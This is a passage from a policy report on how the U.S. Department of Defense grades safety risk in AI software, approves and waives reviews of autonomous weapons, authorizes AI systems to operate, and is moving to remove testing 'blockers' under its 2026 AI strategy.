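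Engineers assess how much control the software has over something dangerous, then combine that with the severity of the possible accident. The result determines the work required. The table shows the results for software whose failure could kill.

| Degree of control | What the software does | Work due | Risk if the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment with no assured chance to intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
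| Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | The same | High |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Needs something else to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, without the code analysis | Serious |
| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
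| No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor provides safety information | None | Not graded |

The last column is the most useful part of the method for anyone fielding unfinished AI. If a program skips work that autonomous software needs, it must record the gap as a High risk. The program manager must then choose, in writing, between paying for the work and preparing a formal risk assessment for acceptance. The manager cannot accept a High risk, so the second option requires asking the service acquisition executive to sign, even if nobody knows what a missing test would have found.

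The risk level, and therefore who can accept the risk, depends largely on how engineers classify the software. If a munition chooses its own target and nobody can stop it in time, its software is classified as autonomous. If the same software only suggests targets to an officer, a program might classify it as influential. Unfinished testing would then be a Medium risk, which the program manager could accept alone.

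That classification is hard to justify. The standard describes influential software as supplying "safety-related" information, a term it reserves for accidents that are Marginal or Negligible. It calls information that could get someone killed "safety-critical". Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions fits the redundant category, but only if the system has several independent safeguards. A program could still argue for the lower category, because the matrix includes a cell for influential software with Catastrophic consequences.

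The required analysis is also hard to apply to AI. Engineers can read the code that runs a neural network, but most of the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can tell what millions of weights will do by reading them. A program office could review only the code and report the analysis as complete. It would be more honest to record that the analysis did not cover the model's learned behaviour, and to treat this as unfinished work.

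An appendix to the standard gives example criteria for grading defects already found in testing by the number of safeguards left. Say the recognition software often mistakes one type of friendly truck for an enemy vehicle. If no independent safeguard would prevent a fatal strike, the risk is High. With one it is Serious, with two Medium, and with three Low. An operator's check or a radio device that identifies friendly vehicles can count as a safeguard. But safeguards have to be independent, so an operator who sees only a red box marked "hostile" shouldn't count, because the box comes from the software that made the mistake.

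### Who inherited the program executive officers' signatures

The engineering instruction assigns acceptance of Serious risks to an official at "program executive officer-level", but the Pentagon has been replacing program executive officers since November 2025. Because the wording refers to a level of management, the authority can continue under a new title. In the Air Force, it has passed to the portfolio acquisition executives. In the Army, there are two possible successors.

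On 4 July 2026, the U.S. Air Force (2026) redesignated the program executive officers in all 17 of its portfolios as portfolio acquisition executives. Its acquisition process guide treats the two titles as synonymous until the service rewrites its policies. A portfolio acquisition executive therefore now signs for Serious risks in the Air Force.

The same order delegated most program decisions to the portfolio executives, with exceptions. An attachment, the U.S. Air Force's *Decision Authority Delegation to PAEs* (2026), lists programs of special interest to the service acquisition executive, including the Joint Fires Network and Kessel Run's software for air operations centres. The Air Force's announcement does not mention safety risk, and under the engineering instruction the grade of a risk determines who signs for it, whoever makes the program's main decisions. A portfolio executive would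 therefore probably still sign for a Serious hazard in the Joint Fires Network, while a more senior official decided whether the program went ahead.

In the Navy and the Space Force, portfolio executives are also the natural successors, though many are temporary. The Navy named five interim portfolio executives and later three more. The Space Force has nine posts, but only four had permanent appointees, according to GovCon Wire's *Space Force Overhauls Capability Procurement Structure With 9 Mission-Focused Portfolio Acquisition Executives*. An interim executive's signature carries the same authority as a permanent executive's, but the interim executive may have left the post by the time an accident happens.

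The Army is splitting the old job differently, replacing program executive officers with "capability program executives", who work under the new portfolio executives, as ExecutiveGov reported. The capability program executive is probably the right signer for Serious risks because that post is closest to the old one, but someone could argue that the authority moved up to the portfolio executive. The Army does not appear to have published a rule that settles this. Until it does, a program would be wise to get the answer in writing, because a risk acceptance signed by the wrong official may not be valid.

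The reform also changes the pressures on the person who signs. Hegseth had criticised the old offices for layered, risk-averse approvals that divided responsibility. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that each portfolio executive would have "cradle-to-grave authority" over programs in one mission area. Giving one executive this authority makes it easier to identify who accepted a Serious risk, but that executive also answers for the delivery date.

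### Where the grading is weak

The engineers who grade the risk often work for the official who accepts it. Under the Department of Defense engineering instruction, the lead systems engineer runs the safety analysis "working for" the program manager. The manager can accept a hazard graded Medium, but for one graded Serious has to go to a superior and get the user representative's concurrence, which takes time and invites questions. Even an honest engineer can feel pressure to choose Medium, especially when the evidence is thin and either grade is defensible.

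The instruction provides a partial check by requiring the service acquisition executive to set up independent review teams, approve their members and receive their findings directly. But smaller programs, which include many AI programs, may draw the team from within their own organisation. The U.S. Navy is also giving its portfolio executives direct authority over technical functions as well as program offices, so the signer at the Serious level may also supervise the people who supply the grade. A simple remedy would be to show the user representative every hazard that could kill, whatever its grade, so that the representative could challenge a doubtful Medium grade before the program manager signed.

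The scale also measures accidents better than failures in battle. A mishap is an unintentional event that causes death, injury or damage. A munition exploding in its launcher clearly qualifies. But if the chemical detector fails to sound during an attack and a platoon dies, the program may record the fault as poor performance instead of a safety hazard, because the enemy caused the deaths. Operational testers should catch such a fault, but no one has to accept the risk at a level that reflects how many soldiers could die.

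The standard covers harm to civilians only partly. It tells programs to consider hazards to the public, and the Pentagon amended it in September 2023 as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) describes the change. If a stray munition lands on a house, the deaths are plainly a mishap. It is less clear how to classify them when software mislabels the house as a command post and an officer orders the strike. The officer meant to destroy the building but not to kill a family, and a program could treat the deaths either as a software hazard or as a targeting mistake. If planners foresaw the civilian deaths and went ahead, the deaths were not an accident, and the risk matrix does not grade them.

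## Senior approval for autonomous weapons

Three senior Pentagon officials must usually approve a weapon that selects its own targets, once before development and again before fielding. This approval is in addition to any signatures for safety risk. The U.S. Department of Defense sets these rules in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), generally called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The review depends on what the weapon does, not on its price or how its hazards are rated, so a cheap drone can need the same approvals as a warship.

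CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to stay "in the loop", though people often describe it in those ways. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

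### Which weapons need the review

A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. It is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The guided munition from the worked example could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. If a gunner picks out one tank and the munition homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the gunner sends it over a valley to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank is a class of targets and not a specific group. A munition that can work both ways needs the review.

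Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on tactics as much as on hardware. A missile that finds its target only after launch still qualifies if crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the targets they chose. If a crew skips those procedures and fires the missile into a crowded area, it may in effect select its own target.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

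- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at objects such as missiles and drones. A sentry gun that fired at people on its own would need the review, even with a guard supervising it.

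The directive does not apply at all to mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who then oversaw the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

Exempt weapons still go through testing and the ordinary acquisition process. Pentagon acquisition rules are supposed to require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. But the directive does not specify who decides whether a weapon needs a review, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity on this point. A working group of officials will advise military departments on request.

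### The approvers and their evidence

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Any of the three officials at each review can stop the weapon by withholding approval. The test director has no vote but sends a representative to the working group that supports the review.

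Before development, the officials mostly examine plans. They check that the design lets people exercise judgement, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask an operator if it cannot. They also check for a plan to test the weapon realistically, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. Testing has to meet a higher standard when the consequences of hitting the wrong target would be worse.

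Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, they need evidence that testing has assessed its performance, reliability and suitability in realistic conditions, and has shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The program must also have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Operators must have shown that they can use the weapon with proper care, and lawyers must have completed a legal review.

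The U.S. Department of Defense directive sets no numerical pass mark, though it tasks the under secretary for research with overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. A weapon that has not undergone a required test is therefore harder to approve than one that performed poorly in it. If nobody tested the munition against decoys, the officials cannot truthfully verify that testing covered enemy countermeasures. But if tests showed that decoys fooled it one time in twenty, they can verify that the testing took place and then decide whether that rate is acceptable.

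The directive closes one gap in section 4171, the statute on operational testing. It defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use by any acquisition route, including as a prototype. The review therefore applies even to small programs, and to weapons labeled experimental once units use them operationally.

### When a changed weapon must return

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if a substantial change puts it outside the scope of the earlier approval. The change can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or in the countermeasures the program expects from an enemy. Adding an autonomous mode to an existing weapon also requires the review, unless an exemption applies.

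What the first approval covers therefore depends largely on how the officials worded it. Suppose they approved the munition for use against "armoured vehicles in open desert". Retraining it to recognise a new enemy tank would probably stay within that scope, but using it in a city would not. If they had written only "ground vehicles", the approval might cover the city too, even though nobody had tested the munition there.

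When engineers retrain a model on fresh data for the same mission, the directive does not settle whether the new weights count as a change to the "algorithms". The program has a strong reason to conclude that they don't, because a change would require two more rounds of senior approval. Those approvals would also be hard to reconcile with the requirement for quick reprogramming, which exists so that engineers can correct dangerous behaviour within days.

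Smaller changes still require testing. After the first operational tests, the program must check that each later change has not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. If a change creates a new operating state, the test director can require more tests. These checks may catch a bad update, but the three senior officials may never learn of it.

### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Only the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries may ask for the waiver, so a military department or field commander has to persuade one of them. Since all four take part in the reviews, an official who wants a weapon fielded could ask the Deputy Secretary to bypass a colleague who objects.

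The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for a waiver, or require the Deputy Secretary to list the missing evidence. It also does not require notice to Congress, though the Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable AI measures in the defence act for fiscal 2026.

The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that officials make before giving them. All other requirements stay in force. The design must still allow for human judgement, the military department must still test the weapon realistically and obtain a legal review, and the people who use it must still obey the law of war. A waiver therefore removes the review by senior officials who would have asked to see the test results, but not the requirement to test. In practice, this may have much the same effect as excusing a missing test.

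When the Deputy Secretary waives the review of an autonomous weapon, nobody has to estimate how often the weapon would hit the wrong target, and no user representative has to concur. This differs from accepting a safety risk, where the signer accepts a specific hazard that engineers have graded.

Neither decision can replace the other. If the autonomous munition has a High safety risk, the service acquisition executive's acceptance of that risk is still required after the Deputy Secretary has waived the review, and the executive's signature does not give a weapon the three approvals it needs. A weapon could therefore reach troops with a waiver for its autonomy and a signed acceptance of its accident risk, without any senior official having examined whether it picks the right targets against a clever enemy.

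### What is known about reviews and waivers

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a count of senior reviews or waivers. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. According to Breaking Defense (2023), this meant either that no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to require review, or that any that did had received a waiver. Congressional researchers also knew of no weapon that had gone through the review by 2019, according to Human Rights Watch. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual systems.

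The first explanation is quite plausible for those years, because most guided weapons then in service attacked targets that a person had chosen, and the exemptions cover most automated defences against missiles. But the evidence predates the 2023 directive and the rapid spread of armed drones, and the Pentagon is now organising for many more such weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. If reviews are still very rare, either the exemptions or the waiver must be keeping many weapons out of review, and outsiders cannot tell which.

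### Software that recommends targets

Software that only recommends targets falls largely outside the review. When the software is part of a weapon, the directive treats finding, identifying and ranking possible targets as semi-autonomous functions, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The testing rules still apply to such a weapon. A planning tool on a headquarters computer may not be a weapon system, and if it is not, the testing rules do not cover it.

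The case for extending the review is that a person's approval may add little. At the pace of Central Command's first day against Iran, a single team working without a break would have had less than a minute and a half for each target, and ten teams about 14 minutes. A 1 percent error rate would produce ten wrong targets, and officers would let one through if they caught nine in ten, or five if they caught only half. Finding out how many they catch requires testing the officers and the software together, and the senior review would at least oblige someone to ask for that test. A flawed ranking tool can also contribute to hundreds of fatal mistakes, compared with one for a munition that picks its own target.

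One argument against extending the review to software that recommends targets is that a person who can reject a recommendation is a safeguard, if that person has time and independent information. An officer who checks a suggested building against recent photographs may catch errors that an autonomous munition would act on. The review would also be slow for software that changes every few weeks, and three officials could not look closely at every update. It would be hard to decide which software to include, because a program that sorts intelligence reports also influences which targets an officer sees, and so does a search engine. If the review covered all of them, it would become a formality, and the officials would have less time for weapons that fire without a human decision.

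The definitions have critics on other grounds too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for an update, warning that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would go further by also setting design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons.

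Extending the present review only to software that recommends targets for attack seems better than extending it to all targeting software. Officials could examine the software along with how many officers check its recommendations and how much time they have. They would repeat the review if the error rate or the pace of work rose past a set limit, and otherwise leave updates to testers. The most useful evidence would come from exercises in which testers plant wrong targets among the recommendations and count how many the officers reject.

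### The 2026 proposals

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly and to update the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

Both houses of Congress have drafted changes in their defence bills for fiscal 2027. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Secretary a year to rewrite the directive and related policies. The new rules would also have to cover AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force, including software for developing targets. The Secretary would sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences, then set approval and testing requirements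 for each category.

Section 1513 does not name the officials who would approve a system or who could waive the rules. The Secretary could keep the three approvals, hand them to portfolio executives, or broaden the present waiver. The section also calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after significant changes to their software, models or data. Such procedures fit section 1512's goal of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their public release, but they could weaken the present rule that a substantially changed weapon must be reviewed again. Congress would receive reports twice a year through 2032, which could supply the missing count of reviews because they would cover which systems the Pentagon had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

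The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would instead write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same three officials would presumably keep approving weapons at each stage. The bill would set testing criteria and make the test director responsible for ensuring that systems work as expected in realistic conditions and are robust against failure. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, similar to the AI incident reporting program that section 1501 of the House bill would set up.

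| | Directive 3000.09 | House section 1513 | Senate committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Three senior officials at each stage | Left to the Secretary | Existing review, written into law |
| Testing required | Realistic testing, with no numerical pass mark | Operational testing in proportion to mission risk and consequences | Criteria in law, with a duty on the test director |
| Who may waive | Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need | Not named | Not named in published summaries |
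| Software that recommends targets | Largely outside the review | Covered by the new policies | Rules cover military AI, but the reach of the review is unclear |

The waiver terms could be the most important part of the Senate bill. If Congress required the review by law without a waiver, the Deputy Secretary could no longer set it aside, because a directive cannot override a statute. That would protect the review from the rewriting that Trump ordered, but it would leave the Pentagon with no lawful way to skip the review in a crisis. A waiver written into the law, with an expiry date and notice to Congress, would be safer than either having no waiver or keeping the Deputy Secretary's current power to set the review aside.

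The test director's new duty may also be hard to carry out because the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Advocates of tighter rules still prefer the Senate version. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, complained that the House draft did not strengthen human oversight and control of autonomous weapons.

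Neither proposal appears to be law as of 5 December 2026. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in mid-July because of the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft, and no agreed text appears to have followed. For now, the 2023 directive and its waiver still apply to programs.

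## Clearing AI software for use, and waiving the rules

Software that recommends targets usually doesn't go through the senior review that autonomous weapons do, but to run on military computers it still needs an authorization to operate, which is a designated official's decision that a system's security risk is acceptable. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) requires this authorization for every system with digital capabilities before it begins operations, including weapons, planning tools and standalone computers. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to remove whatever slowed the fielding of AI, and ordered the creation of a board that can waive many of the department's rules.

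### The evidence and the decision

Under the U.S. Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025), only the authorising official can accept the security risk on the organisation's behalf. Authorising officials must be government employees and cannot delegate this decision. In the Army, they are generals or civilians of similar rank.

The program gives the official a security plan, which lists the protections the system should have, along with an assessor's report on how well they work and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. The protections, called controls, range from encryption to rules about who may log in. The federal catalogue has more than 1,000 controls, and most military systems need several hundred of them, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

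The quality of this evidence varies widely. Carroll found that an assessment could be a phone call, a review of paperwork or a physical inspection. One official with only a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems, so a package that looks complete and familiar tends to pass more easily, regardless of how secure the system is.

The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or give interim permission for testing only. With the chemical detector, for example, the official might allow its software on one base's network for six months while the vendor fixes a fault in its activity logs. The Pentagon keeps its detailed definitions of these decisions on a website that requires military credentials. The U.S. Army's *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025) threatens to refuse approval to financial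 systems that fail a cyber audit, because auditors kept finding the same faults. An official can also downgrade or revoke an approval at any time.

Security risk has its own grades, separate from the safety matrix. If the grade is High or Very High, the chief information officer of the military department or agency must record agreement or disagreement before the authorising official approves the system, and may add directions. But the Department of Defense instruction does not require the chief information officer to agree. A user representative also takes part, but cannot block the signature as the representative can for Serious and High risks under the safety rules.

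### How long an approval lasts

An authorization can last up to three years, though Carroll notes that a program with one year of funding may get only one year. The three-year term applies only if there is no major change to the system's cybersecurity, according to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2023). An AI vendor may release several new models in that time.

A significant change may require a new review, but the Pentagon has not defined "significant" precisely. A program manager with an urgent update can either release it and hope the official agrees it was minor, or wait months while troops use a version with known faults.

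Continuous authorization is meant to solve this problem. The official approves the process by which developers build, scan and release software, and the developers can then issue updates without a new authorization for each one. The Air Force software unit Kessel Run began working this way in 2018, and the Pentagon set criteria for the whole department in 2024. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, announced in September 2025, also relies on automated tests and constant monitoring, but Carroll considers it too new to judge. For AI, the approved process would need to test the model's behaviour as well as scan its code. Otherwise, developers could keep issuing secure updates while the model's performance declined.

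### Relying on another organisation's approval

An authorising official can reuse the evidence behind another official's approval instead of ordering the same tests again. The Pentagon calls this reciprocity and encourages it, but the second official usually still makes a separate decision.

The organisation that receives a system may not refuse to deploy it, however, if the Pentagon's Information Security Risk Management Committee has accepted the risk on behalf of the whole department. A unit could therefore have to install software that its own authorising official would have rejected. By contrast, under the U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for the Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025), a system's authorising official cannot accept risk beyond the firewall of that official's own network.

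Carroll uses a hypothetical AI drone swarm that the Air Force has approved to show how reciprocity fails. An Army official agrees to look at the Air Force's package, but struggles with its format, cares about different controls and declines to authorise the system. The program manager could appeal to the Pentagon's chief information officer, but units need the drones, so the manager builds a second package. If the swarm also handles the most sensitive intelligence data, the intelligence agencies must approve it separately.

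Carroll wants the Pentagon to make reciprocity automatic for defined classes of system that meet published minimum controls, with exceptions for systems such as nuclear command. AI "red teams" would continuously attack the systems to look for weaknesses. Automatic reciprocity would save a lot of duplicated work. But Carroll also describes "authorizing official shopping", in which programs look for any official who will take them on and have an incentive to choose one who asks for less. If every organisation had to accept every approval, the most lenient official would in effect set the standard for all of them, so the published controls would have to be strict enough to be sufficient by themselves.

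### What a security approval leaves out

An authorization to operate does not show that an AI model gives good answers. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the security process informs developmental and operational testing but does not replace it, and a separate instruction covers tests of whether a system performs its function. The test results that programs must send to the authorizing official cover cybersecurity.

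The chemical detector could earn a three-year authorization by encrypting its data, logging every user and installing every patch on time, and still fail to sound an alarm during an attack in a dust storm. The official who authorized it would not have overlooked anything, because the package does not need to include the detector's error rate.

The approval may be weak evidence even of whether the model can withstand attack. An enemy can fool a model by painting a pattern on a vehicle, without breaking into any computer, so a firewall is no defence. Carroll describes assessors who do not know how AI systems work asking engineers for documents that cannot be produced for a trained model. The approval package may then look complete even though nobody has tried to deceive the model.

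A new model may not need its own authorization. The instruction exempts software below the level of a whole system, and this software goes through a shorter assessment instead. If a vendor swaps the language model inside an approved planning tool, the program could treat the new model as a component. The program would then have to decide whether the swap was significant enough to review the whole tool again.

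### The Army's command prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

In an internal memo on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, told the Army to treat it as "very high risk". An enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetected access to it, according to the Reuters account in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

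Chiulli's findings included all three kinds of test deficiency. Two were failures, because any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. Some applications from other companies had never had an Army security assessment, so a test was missing. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, which is another failure. Three more each had over 200 possible weaknesses that still needed assessing, so their results were unclear.

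Chiulli also blamed how the Army was running the project. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes the memo as describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

As authorising official, Chiulli could accept or refuse the risk. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, would have had to record agreement or disagreement before any approval at that level of risk. The Army guidance, which Garciga had signed in April, adds steps when the system's owner cannot fix a High or Very High risk. Army Cyber Command first runs its own risk assessment. If the risk is still High, a council of three-star officers and their civilian equivalents recommends what to do. Garciga's office co-chairs that council with the Army's head of operations and plans. Connecting the system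 to the wider Army network requires another approval from the officials who protect that network.

Garciga replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting security weaknesses by urgency and reducing them. That describes fixing the weaknesses rather than accepting them. ExecutiveGov reported that the Army had resolved the risks. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform.

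These replies may all be true. The memo was about four weeks old when it became public, and engineers can add access controls and activity logs in that time. Palantir's statement covers only its own product, while Chiulli was concerned with NGC2 as a whole and the other companies' applications running on it. Anduril also cited a live-fire exercise in Colorado, where soldiers fired 26 artillery missions and the crew with the new software was much faster than the crew without it. The exercise is good evidence of speed, but it does not show whether an intruder could have read or changed the firing data. An independent retest would have been more convincing than any of the statements.

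The program continued after the memo. In December 2025, Congress was considering a defence bill that would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army met certain conditions, according to The Washington Times (2025). The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced in June that the system was moving from prototyping to delivery, with Anduril in charge of its shared data layer. By August, Army leaders called the system "ready to scale".

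The Army had changed its security checks by then. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that security teams now scan new software continuously, and that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. If the Army applies those checks consistently, they resolve the complaint about unassessed applications. The process worked well in that respect, because Chiulli found serious faults in a prototype, put them in writing and kept his career, becoming the Army's acting chief information officer by February 2026.

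The Army is now automating more of this work. In October it opened a faster route for approving vendors' software, and it plans to have advanced AI models help with the security tests (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). AI is also helping to write the software, and Pentagon guidance on the practice took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). AI reviewers could find flaws that an overworked assessor would miss. But if the same model writes and checks the code, it may miss the same mistake twice, so the Army should use a different model for each task and keep people testing the results.

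### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 treats military AI as a race. In it, the Department of War (2026) tells its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for forces to have the latest models within 30 days of public release. The Department also makes the ability to meet that schedule a primary criterion for buying models.

The deadline is the same for every use. One project in the strategy, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million civilian and military staff, many of whom will use them for office work. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A new model that is slightly worse than the last does little harm in its first month if it writes memos, but could do a great deal if it helps to select targets.

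The strategy also calls for a "wartime approach to blockers". Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate blockers to data sharing, authorizations to operate, testing, certification and contracting, among other things. This could mean removing whatever delays authorizations and tests, such as missing staff or duplicate forms, which would get the evidence to officials sooner, or it could mean that authorizations and tests are themselves the blockers. The end of the sentence, "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", favours the second reading.

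In his speech introducing the strategy, Hegseth said that barriers to data sharing, authority to operate and testing are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The speech did not settle who accepts the risk when AI is fielded with known test deficiencies.

The strategy directs the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board may waive requirements not imposed by an act of Congress and may pass other obstacles up for immediate resolution. Hegseth said those cases would go to the Deputy Secretary.

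The strategy does not name the board's members or require the board to record which evidence a program will lack. It also sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not specify who accepts the risk afterwards. If the board excuses a program from a security assessment, the authorising official must still decide whether the system may operate, but with less information.

The board is also organizationally close to the people who want speed. The Chief Digital and AI Office has been under the same under secretary since August 2025, and the strategy requires it to measure how quickly the main AI projects deploy. The under secretary receives those measurements every month, and so will hear about every late project but may never learn of a fault that a cancelled test would have found.

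### What the board can waive

The strategy does not list which requirements can be waived, so the last column of this table is an interpretation based on where each rule comes from.

| Requirement | Source | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| A security program for the department's systems and data | Federal Information Security Modernization Act | No |
| Deadlines for authorizations, appeals against delay and reports to Congress | Defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1521 | No |
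| Completed testing and the test director's report before full production, for major weapon programs | Title 10, section 4171 | No |
| The contents of the authorization package, and the chief information officer's recorded view of a High risk | Department of Defense instruction | Probably, if the department still meets the security act |
| Operational testing of most other AI programs | Department of Defense instruction and manual | Probably |
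| Signed acceptance of safety risks | Department of Defense standard and engineering instruction | Probably |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear, because the directive reserves its waiver for the Deputy Secretary |

The security act requires the Pentagon to protect its systems, but the Pentagon writes most of the detailed procedure itself. The board would therefore take much less legal risk by shortening an authorization package than by letting a system run without any security decision. Congress also wrote Section 1521 on the assumption that authorizations would continue. It set time limits for them and required written reasons for delays and twice-yearly reports on how many authorizations officials grant and refuse.

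Some rules in the "probably" rows already limit who can waive them. For instance, only the test director can excuse a program from gathering data that an operational test requires. Hegseth's strategy is newer than that rule and comes from a higher official, so the board might claim that it can waive the requirement too. But a general permission to waive rules does not clearly override a specific rule that gives that power to someone else. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing the board's charter.

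The distinction between statutory and non-statutory rules leaves AI unusually exposed to test waivers. Section 4171 applies to a fighter aircraft whatever the board decides. But most of the tests required for a cheap model that ranks targets come from the Pentagon's own instructions, and the board can probably waive those.

It is hard to establish how often the board has waived a rule. The strategy does not require it to publish its waivers, and no published waiver is easy to find. The board may have granted very few, or spent its time on harmless paperwork such as duplicate forms.

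Congress may give the 30-day goal more weight than the tests. Section 1512 of the House defence bill for fiscal 2027 would put that goal into law. If it passes as drafted, a program manager who couldn't meet both the goal and the testing rules would find it easier to give up the testing rules, because they can be waived.

### The President's memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump on 5 June, orders the removal of barriers to deploying AI and tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay. But it also requires rigorous measures, including testing and evaluation, to check that AI is secure and works properly.

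That second requirement is not a statute, so the board could waive it under the strategy's wording. But the board gets its authority from the Secretary, who cannot set aside a presidential order. The memorandum therefore probably gives testing a minimum level of protection that it lacked in January, though a low one. It sets no pass mark, does not list the tests a model must undergo, and creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

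Kane and Chaudhry's criticism that no office is responsible for assurance needs some qualification. The memorandum gave the Secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It gave other officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on how agencies govern their use of AI. But it does not create an office to make sure that each program uses the test methods.

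The Pentagon already has an office that could help, but it is short of staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO found that the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, though the military departments and agencies do most of the practical work and the central office mainly gives guidance. Officials told GAO that the office had two aims, to build trust through rigorous testing and to streamline the rules that slow adoption.

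GAO recommended that the Chief Digital and AI Office address its staffing needs and define who does what in the forum where officials resolve responsible-AI problems. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar issues.

### Whether delay is the greater risk

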